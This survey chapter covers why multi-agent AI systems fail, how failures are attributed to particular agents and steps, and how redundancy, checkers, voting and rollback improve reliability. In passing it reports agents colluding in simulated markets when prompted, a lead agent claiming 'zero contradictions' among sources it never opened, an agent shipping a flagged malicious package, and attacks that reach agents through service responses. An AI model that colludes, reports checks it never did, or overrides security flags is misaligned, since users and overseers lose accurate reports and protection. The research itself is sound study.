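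The cause is still in dispute. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly denied that the problem was systemic and blamed one badly timed trade by someone who did not know how few buyers there were. An earlier sale of the same size gives Daly's argument some support. The fund paid more attention to price and timing in that sale, which took more than five hours instead of twenty minutes. But the algorithm sold fewer than half of its contracts while the price was falling, and the rest as the price recovered.

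In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may also have contributed to the crash, but he had used the same trick on many other days when no crash followed.

These explanations are compatible, since removing any one of several conditions might have prevented the crash. Choosing one condition as the cause is partly a decision about blame. For predicting such failures, it matters more that ordinary testing would probably have missed the loop. A developer who tested the selling algorithm on recorded market data would have seen it sell steadily at 9% of volume, because recorded volume does not rise in response to the algorithm's orders.

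### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures by the agents' goals and whether their designers want them to cooperate. **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, so that they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. **Collusion** is unwanted cooperation, as between firms that should compete.

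An experiment in their report illustrates miscoordination. One GPT-3.5 model learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following US practice, and another learned to pull over to the left, following Indian practice. When the two drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, so testing each model in its own country would not have revealed the problem. Pairs trained on the same rule would have been a better baseline than untrained models for isolating the effect of mixing the rules.

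As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent could gain by taking a little more, but the resource collapsed if they all did. An agent's share may therefore look reasonable on its own and still be too much when added to the others'. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

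Their example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm but rose by 28% if both did. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted an algorithm from changes in how they set prices, so the 28% figure is an estimate. An inspector who watched a single algorithm compete with a human manager would have found no problem.

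Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents can act on more effectively. Failures in which each agent serves its own owner well are therefore the least likely to disappear as models improve.

### Agents that work for different owners

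In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, under such conditions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiations. Each agent represented a different person or organisation, or a different role within one. It had its own files and passwords and could reach the others only by sending messages.

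Lead agents often contacted nobody, even when a directory listed who was available. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the prompt mentioned that another agent held the missing documents. In an antitrust case, the lead agent reported that it had not received an expert's report and a file of sales data. Two agents it had never contacted held both. A developer who tested the lead agent only with prompts that named the agent to contact would have concluded that it delegated well.

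Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without having opened any of the four itself. The researchers conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable agent. It may be even less reliable than that, because when agents work in a chain and never check one another, every agent's errors affect the result, not just those of the least reliable one.

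When agents noticed a problem, they often could not or did not act on it. In one software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package but had no authority to stop the release, and the agent with that authority shipped the package anyway. Checks happened reliably only where the system enforced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and rejecting them if they differed too much.

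When the prompt suggested collusion, some models colluded in almost every simulated market, while others refused. No model colluded without that suggestion. This result is more reassuring than the German petrol prices, but the pricing algorithms there had months to adapt to each other, and the simulated agents did not.

These findings concern which failures occur, not how often. Automated tools did most of the labelling and may have missed cases, such as when an agent did check a claim. Each company's models ran in their own software, so the study cannot separate the effects of the models from those of the software.

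In many of these runs, it is easy to identify an agent that should have done better, but the negotiations are closer to a failure with no faulty component. In 73 of 175 valid agreements, buyer and seller filed matching contracts even though other terms would have made one side better off without making the other worse off. The contracts satisfied both sides' limits. Recognizing that better terms existed required knowing both sides' private valuations, and neither agent could see the other's.

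## Why the cause of a failure is hard to find

Engineers need to know what caused a bad report to prevent another one. **Failure attribution** means identifying which agent and which step caused a failed run. Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point where they fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently and deliver a wrong result many steps after the decision that caused it.

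### What hides the cause

Because of this delay, the most obvious problem in a trace is often a consequence of an earlier error. *Error Trace Regression* gives the example of a planning error at step 3 that corrupts an agent's memory and tool calls for fifty steps before anything visibly goes wrong. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a team of agents that had to find a number in a university paper. One agent searched the web with an inaccurate description at step 3 and made the same mistake when it tried again at step 21. A language model used to find the cause selected a file-reading step instead, where the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

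A run can also contain several errors, each enough to make the final report wrong. Suppose the searcher finds a market size for the wrong year, and the analyst separately misreads thousands of units as millions. If an engineer corrects only the year, the report is still wrong, and the engineer may conclude that the year was not the cause. The same can happen with the units, so testing one fix at a time would wrongly rule out both errors.

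Other errors do harm only in combination. Suppose the searcher leaves a cell blank because a country has published no figure, and the analyst's program counts blanks as zero. The blank is reasonable, and the program works on every complete table, but together they make the European total too low. Fixing either one would have made the total correct, so the same test would identify both as causes.

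These tests assume that the engineer can run the task again and change only one thing. But models choose their words partly at random, and websites change between runs. If the report-writing system succeeds in 60% of runs, one success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Even five successes in a row would happen about 8% of the time if the repair had no effect.

Saving a copy of the system partway through a run helps to find the cause of a failure, but the copy may be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so none of the randomness came from a language model. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools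 failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states did not record the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all the copies continued from the same wrong place. Restoring the correct position removed every difference between the copies and the original run. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have thought the replay was exact. Comparing final results would not have revealed the problem either, because they were the same in every case.

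Finally, many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it read. If the analyst treats last year's sales as current, a developer reading such a log cannot tell whether the analyst ignored the date or never received it, and the two problems need different fixes. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs from an earlier benchmark that recorded only outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of these runs, developers could not reliably find the cause.

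### Three definitions of a cause

Even with a complete trace, the answer depends on what counts as the cause. Researchers use three definitions.

The **decisive error** is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. To test a step, an engineer asks whether the system would have succeeded if that action had been correct and everything before it had stayed the same.

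The **point of no return** is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Chen and colleagues use this definition and take account of each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for catching such errors misses it, they blame the later agent, because the system could still have recovered until then.

A **set of defensible answers** contains every step that a competent expert might reasonably blame for a failure, with the reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes this definition because experts disagree about how a run should have gone. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts blame each one.

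Suppose a client asks the report-writing system for a forecast of sales of air-to-water heat pumps, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | Agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asked the searcher for heat-pump sales, without mentioning air-to-water pumps |
| 2 | Searcher | Found sales of 2 million and noted that the figure covered all types |
| 3 | Analyst | Calculated a forecast from the 2 million |
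| 4 | Writer | Presented the forecast as one for air-to-water pumps |
| 5 | Reviewer | Approved the draft, despite instructions to check it against the request and the notes |

The decisive error is step 1, because the searcher would have looked for the right figure if the planner had passed on the client's restriction. The point of no return is step 5, where the reviewer had the last chance to send the draft back.

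Three experts might rank the steps differently. All three blame step 4, where the writer gave the forecast a label that contradicted the searcher's note. Two also blame step 1, but the third thinks a broad search was a sensible start. Only one blames step 5, because the others see the reviewer as a last resort. The set therefore contains steps 4, 1 and 5, ordered by how many experts blame each.

An engineer could probably have saved this report by repairing any one of the planner, the writer or the reviewer. But failure rates calculated from the labels depend on the definition used. If the system often failed in this way, labeling decisive errors would give the planner a high failure rate, while labeling points of no return would give the reviewer a high rate for the same runs.

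Each definition also handles some cases badly. If two errors are each enough to ruin a report, no single correction saves it, so there is no decisive error. If two errors do harm only together, the earlier one counts as decisive merely because it came first. Because the system's behavior is partly random, it might succeed in eight of ten reruns after a correction at step 1, and someone then has to decide whether that is often enough to call step 1 the cause.

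If the point of no return is taken literally, it usually comes very late, because a later agent might always notice the mistake. Annotators therefore have to decide which later agents were responsible for noticing it. Experts working independently for Chen and colleagues agreed reasonably well about this, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

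None of the definitions deals well with failures in which no component is at fault. When the reviewer flagged the client's only forecast and the writer deleted it, both agents followed their instructions. Changing either action would have prevented the failure, so someone looking for a decisive error would blame an agent for a fault in the system's design.

### How often people and models agree on the step

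The first benchmark for failure attribution, Who&When, came out in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts discussed each run until they agreed on which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error. In the initial tests, GPT-4o received the log and had to identify the agent and the step. According to figures compiled by Ge and colleagues, the best prompt for finding agents was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for random choice. The best prompt for finding steps was right 13.5% of the time, slightly below the 14.4% for random choice. When GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the task, the best results rose to 54.6% for agents and 19.7% for steps.

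Part of the difficulty was that the logs left out what the agents had read. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs that include every agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. A model that could search these traces, and knew the correct answer to the task, identified the agent that caused the failure 65.9% of the time and the step that caused it 30.3% of the time. When the researchers removed the inputs and the information about the system's design, the model's accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. With the full traces, letting the model rerun the system from suspected steps raised its step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

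In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, the model was much worse at locating early errors than late ones. It found the faulty step in 52% of runs when that step was in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early. In the other two systems, accuracy was about the same for early and late errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's long cycles of exploring and replanning delay the visible effects of an early mistake.

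A study by In and colleagues tested how much the human labels depend on who provides them. Three experienced engineers independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. This took about 346 hours in total, roughly half an hour per person for a typical run of 33 steps. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

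This overstates the disagreement about the main cause, because a strict expert who marked many minor mistakes would disagree with a lenient one even if both thought the same step mattered most. Still, it suggests that a benchmark with one correct step per run will count some reasonable answers as wrong.

In and colleagues conclude that language models only appeared to be bad at finding the causes of failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one cause per failure. They had each model read every run three times, combined its answers into a ranking of likely causes and compared this with the experts' ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by hand-built systems, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs by automatically designed systems, where random rankings scored 0.31.

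The models found useful information in the logs. But this scale gives partial credit for a list of candidates, so a good score doesn't mean that a model can pick the most important step. A list may still be enough for an engineer who is willing to check several steps. Combining models from different companies improved the lists further. For example, one group of three models scored 0.50 on the hand-built systems, higher than any of the three alone.

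### Four kinds of method

The simplest way to find the error is to have a language model read the trace. The model can read the whole trace at once, go through the steps in order until it finds the error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining trace contains it. Some traces are too long to fit into a model's context, so *SAFARI* gives the model tools for searching the trace and a place to keep notes.

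Another approach is to run the failed task many times and compare the runs. Ge and colleagues built FAMAS, a tool that repeats the task 20 times. A language model reduces each log to a list of agents, actions and results, and groups entries that mean the same thing. FAMAS then gives each action a score based on the average of the share of failed runs that contain the action and, among all runs that contain it, the share that failed.

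Suppose 12 of the 21 runs of a heat-pump task fail, including the original. A search that omits the year occurs in 10 failed runs and 1 successful one, so it scores (10/12 + 10/11)/2, or 0.87. Writing a plan occurs in all 21 runs and scores (12/12 + 12/21)/2, or 0.79. The search is therefore more likely to be the cause.

FAMAS also adjusts these scores for how active each agent is and how often it repeats an action. The adjustments raised the share of runs in Who&When where it found the right step from 21.2% to 29.4%. The method takes about 105 minutes per failure on average, and it has little to compare if every run fails. A consequence of the error, such as an apology to the client, may also occur in failed runs as regularly as the error itself.

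Researchers use causal inference to try to separate the causes of a failure from its consequences. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first map which agents use which other agents' outputs. They then estimate each agent's importance by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across combinations of agents. Finally, they simulate how much better the result would have been if the agent had done its job normally, and multiply that improvement by the agent's importance.

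For example, suppose the searcher and the analyst each have an importance of 0.5, and the failed report has a quality of 0.2. If a normal searcher would have raised the quality to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, the searcher's score is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If a normal analyst would have raised it only to 0.4, which is still too low for the report to succeed, the analyst's score is zero. A similar analysis of the searcher's steps then identifies the likely error.

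Ma and colleagues report a step accuracy of up to 36.2% in tests on Who&When and another benchmark. However, their method simulates the corrected runs instead of carrying them out, so its conclusions depend on how accurate the simulation is. It also assumes that influence never runs in a circle, which is not true of a writer and a reviewer who pass drafts back and forth. Part of the theory is also confusing. The paper reverses the data-flow arrows and describes the result as pointing from cause to effect, but in its own example a bad upstream agent harms a downstream one, so the original arrows already pointed from cause to effect.

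Detectors can be trained on labelled examples to recognise faulty steps. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts the text of each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. A small neural network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, because a mistake may become apparent only from later steps, and compares each step with all the others. It gives every step an error score, slightly raised for earlier steps because later problems are often consequences of earlier ones.

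Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder's network on 4,168 failed runs in which a language model had written new events around a known error. StepFinder found the step that caused the failure in 29.6% of the Who&When runs from automatically designed systems and 23.0% of those from hand-built ones. When it could name three candidates, it included the right step in about 60% and 30% of these runs, respectively. It takes less than a second per run on the automatically designed systems.

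The detector in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also builds a profile of each agent from all its steps, so that it can judge whether a step fits the agent's role. The researchers trained it on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs described in *AgenTracer*, and tested it on other runs from the same collection. It found 63.3% of the steps that caused the failures, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no special training, found 32.7%. On Who&When, without further training, ASCon found 20.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 22.3%, so the advantage from training disappeared.

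All the results in the next table are for Who&When, but the methods had different kinds of help. For example, FAMAS could rerun the systems, and StepFinder had trained on runs made for this benchmark.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the log, best prompt for each column | 51.9% | 13.5% | Ge and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the log | 58.7% | 22.3% | Jiang and colleagues |
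| FAMAS compares 20 reruns | 57.6% | 29.4% | Ge and colleagues |
| StepFinder, average over all runs | not tested | 27.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| ASCon, trained on other runs | 45.7% | 20.1% | Jiang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the log and ASCon's scores | 67.4% | 43.5% | Jiang and colleagues |

The combination in the last row did much better than either of its parts. A detector that is often wrong can still point a model to a few suspicious steps, which the model can then examine in context. Even so, the combination missed the labelled step in more than half of the runs.

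### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid disputes about the cause of a failure by introducing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* introduces a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs made by fault injection. For each one, its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the inserted error is known to be the cause.

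Detectors do far better on these runs. The detector in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the right step in 88.5% of them, compared with 62.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model without special training. On a second benchmark, with different agent systems and another source of failures, its lead over Qwen was much smaller, 27.1% to 23.9%.

Some of the planted errors are easy to find because of how they were inserted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in runs of one agent that plays text games, inserting the error also removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time. On another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on planted errors. GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures, which are the ones engineers need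 to explain. REPA's test of choosing which agent to repair has a similar limitation, because its faults were created by disabling agents.

### Confirming a suspected cause

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can establish a cause just by reading a finished trace, because something that occurs in many failed runs need not have caused them. Their example is ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks that they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through the response of an online service and the rest through local files. That is about the share one would expect if both routes were equally dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack through a service response. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell which route was more dangerous.

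The same objection applies to counts of failure categories, such as those in MAST, and to many methods that define a cause by what would have happened without it. *Who Broke the System?*, for instance, looks for the decisive error, but its judge estimates the effect of a correction from the log without actually making the correction.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter standard. Researchers should restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. They should repeat this several times unless they have shown that replay is exact. Before running these tests, they should measure whether the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the methods they reviewed.

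The ChainSWE experiments come close to isolating one cause of failure. Coding agents fixed several bugs in the same program, one after another. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the program to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to work with the results of their earlier repairs. The difference measures how much those earlier results hurt the agents' performance, which researchers could not have measured by reading the traces.

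Restoring a program to an earlier state is easier than undoing its actions in the world. If the searcher has deleted a file, editing the message that mentions the deletion does not bring the file back, so an engineer who corrects only the message tests a situation that could never have occurred.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Engineers with full access to their own system can still take weeks to find the cause of a failure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how some users received worse answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. The faults were in the servers and software that run the models, not in a team of agents, but the engineers faced most of the same obstacles in diagnosing them.

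On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the load sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The problem became serious only when the error and the load change combined. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with the load change because it was so routine.

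Two more bugs appeared in the meantime. A wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, or obvious mistakes in code. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each word and removed a workaround dating from December 2024, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

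The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation and pointed to no single cause. The word-selection bug was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there as a precaution.

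Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes it more reliable but also made its faults harder to detect. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the bad answers. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

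### Who can be held responsible

These studies are about repairing systems, but they also suggest why legal blame would be hard to assign. If one company had supplied the planner in the failed heat-pump run and another the reviewer, which company's product was at fault would depend on how "cause" was defined. The disagreement among In and colleagues' experts suggests that one expert's reading of the trace would be weak evidence against either company.

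Assigning responsibility also depends on who has the records. Chen and colleagues note that people who investigate agents on someone else's platform may see only the outputs. In August 2025, a company that had built a product on Claude could show its customers a bad answer, but not that the answer came from the wrong server. Only Anthropic could establish that, and it published the finding. Deployers and users would find the standard proposed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp even harder to meet, because it requires restoring the system and running it again.

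## When added components make a system more reliable

An added component brings new ways to fail, but it can also stop other components' errors from reaching the client. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out when the benefit outweighs the risk. His 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that a machine can be far more reliable than its parts if those parts meet certain conditions.

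### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann's basic part was a majority gate, which receives three yes-or-no signals and passes on the more common one. The gate itself gives the wrong output with probability ε. Suppose three copies of a machine compute the same signal and each is independently wrong with probability η. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the gate's output is wrong with probability

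ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the gate fails 1% of the time and each copy is wrong 5% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. Tripling the improved machine and voting again lowers this to 1.1%. Further rounds achieve little, because the result cannot be more reliable than the last gate. If gates fail more than a sixth of the time, repeated voting makes the output less reliable, until it is no better than a coin toss.

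A complete machine of this kind needs gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, because some of them have to combine signals that legitimately differ. It also needs about three times as many gates for each step added to its longest chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would need more gates than there are electrons in the universe. Von Neumann therefore designed a second machine, which carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of wires. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and as a no if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra gates bring the wires back towards agreement. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time and 14,000 wires in each bundle, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes could run for eight hours between errors. With 25% more wires in each bundle, it would be 1,600 times more reliable.

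These results hold only if the parts are reliable enough to begin with and their errors are independent. Von Neumann shuffled the wires between operations to keep errors from becoming correlated. Without the shuffling, he warned, a machine that feeds its output back into its input might retain and perpetuate its errors, much as self-conditioning language models do. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part always has the same error rate. Later theory added that a machine must keep repairing its memory as well as its calculations, because stored information decays (Gács, 1986).

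### What a check adds and what it costs

Most AI systems use a checker instead of thousands of copies. If a step goes wrong with probability e, the checker catches a share d of the errors, and the agent corrects the errors caught, the error rate falls to e(1 − d).

This assumes that the agent always corrects an error once the checker has found it, and that the checker never objects to correct work. Suppose instead that the agent corrects a share c of the errors the checker catches. The checker also flags a share f of correct results, and the agent spoils a share g of these when it revises them. The error rate after the check is then

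e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)fg.

The table shows the effect of a checker that catches 90% of errors and flags 10% of correct results. The agent corrects 80% of the errors caught and spoils 20% of the correct results flagged.

| Error rate before the check | Error rate after it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.1% |

The same checker greatly improves a poor agent's work but quadruples a very good agent's error rate, because a good agent leaves it few errors to catch and many correct results to spoil. An engineer also has to measure d on the mistakes the agent actually makes. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 90% of planted mistakes but only 20% of the searcher's, because it found the same bad page as the searcher.

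### Models that revise their own answers

The simplest check to add is to have the agent revise its own answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to do this without new information. On school mathematics, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 percentage points, even though it changed 19.1% of the right answers to wrong ones. Such a gain is possible only if many first answers are wrong. A model that started at 95% accuracy and lost the same share of its right answers would drop 18 points and could gain at most five by correcting the rest.

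Models that revise their own answers turn fewer right answers wrong when they can verify them. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. On that task, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and made at most 2.1% of all answers wrong that had been right. On reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that figure reached 13.25% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also corrected 12.75% of all answers, so its accuracy was almost unchanged.

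Averaged over the models, revision still helped on every benchmark. But in the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, too often to have really been checking its work, and its score fell.

Self-correction may also become less effective as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder. Three older models are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors but also correct a smaller share of them.

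### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues came closest to von Neumann's approach with language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would probably make a mistake within the first hundred.

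MAKER calls a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each vote on each move. The prompt contains only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so old mistakes cannot build up in the context. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose that only two answers are possible, that votes are independent and that each is right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w votes against it and w + k for it. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so the right answer wins the vote with probability

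p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 with a single vote, and 99³ to 1 (about 970,000 to 1) if an answer must lead by three votes to win.

| Lead required | Chance of choosing wrongly at one step | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
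| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from three to four takes a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect run from one in three to nearly certain. MAKER needed a lead of only three because GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error rate, about one wrong move in a thousand when its answers were of normal length. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The actual run took more than three million calls and contained no errors.

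The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Very long answers usually came from confused, repetitive reasoning, and about 10% of them were wrong. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is the kind of coincidence that makes voting fail.

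Engineers could predict MAKER's reliability from its parts. Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on a random sample of moves, calculated the vote lead needed for a 95% chance of success, then ran the whole task. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each round of voting, as the theory predicted.

One move nevertheless took 18 rounds. In several answers, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one, for no apparent reason. The right answer eventually won, but a slightly more confusing position could have made the run fail. If the model is right only 40% of the time at some step and makes the same mistake every other time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right choice to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. Testing would probably miss such a step, because a random sample of 10,000 moves has only about a 1% chance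 of including any particular move.

### Work without a list of steps

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and acknowledge that a computer program could have solved the puzzle without a language model. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a known plan reliably. By contrast, when the report-writing system starts work, nobody knows which pages the searcher will need to open, and voting on every step of a bad plan would only make the system follow that plan more reliably. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents propose and vote on ways to divide up a multiplication, though each problem still had one exact answer. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

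MAKER can count votes because it only has to check whether two moves are identical. If one searcher reports sales of 2 million heat pumps and another reports 1.9 million, excluding reversible air conditioners, both may be right, and someone has to decide whether they agree. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER as an example of error correction, excludes general debate between models from its theory because messages in a debate can be persuasive but wrong. *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that many open-ended tasks have no external verifier, whereas a program can test code by running it.

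A verifier's mistakes limit what repeated attempts can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed systems that generate several answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. On one set of mathematics problems, AI judges accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. If an agent is right 70% of the time on a problem, 81% of the answers that such a judge accepts are right. More attempts raise the chance that the judge accepts an answer, but the accepted answer is still right only 81% of the time.

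Asking more judges did not help on these problems. When a majority of nine votes replaced a single vote, the acceptance rate rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so accepted answers were no more likely to be right. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. But on hard science questions, using nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the system's success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

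A system that rejects work also needs something to replace it with. One agent repaired 32.5% of a set of real software faults in a single attempt. When the system discarded repairs that a verifier rated less than 50% likely to be right, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were correct and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's method chooses settings from a small trial with known answers. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

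A verifier may also miss a larger share of errors when developers improve the agent it checks. Iyengar found that the standard tests for a set of short programming problems passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right. The trend held across 17 models, but all of them are well behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date. Verifiers can improve too. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria made it easier to pick the best of several attempts at long agent tasks.

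Shared errors limit the benefit of voting in ordinary work, as they do in tests. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models judged how real events had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time. The correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, and the actual vote was right less often than that 91%.

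### Going back to an earlier state

If an agent has already overwritten a file, noticing the error does not restore it. **Rollback** returns a system to a **checkpoint**, a saved copy of an earlier state. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues tested rollback in *AgentRewind* (2026) on 82 long engineering tasks. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement its work had not met. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

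| What happened after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent started again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent returned to a checkpoint of its choice, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| The agent continued, and a monitor reviewed every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |

In one task, the agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. An agent that continued from there could not recreate the files exactly. An agent that started over recovered the files but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. An agent that could roll back went back to before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

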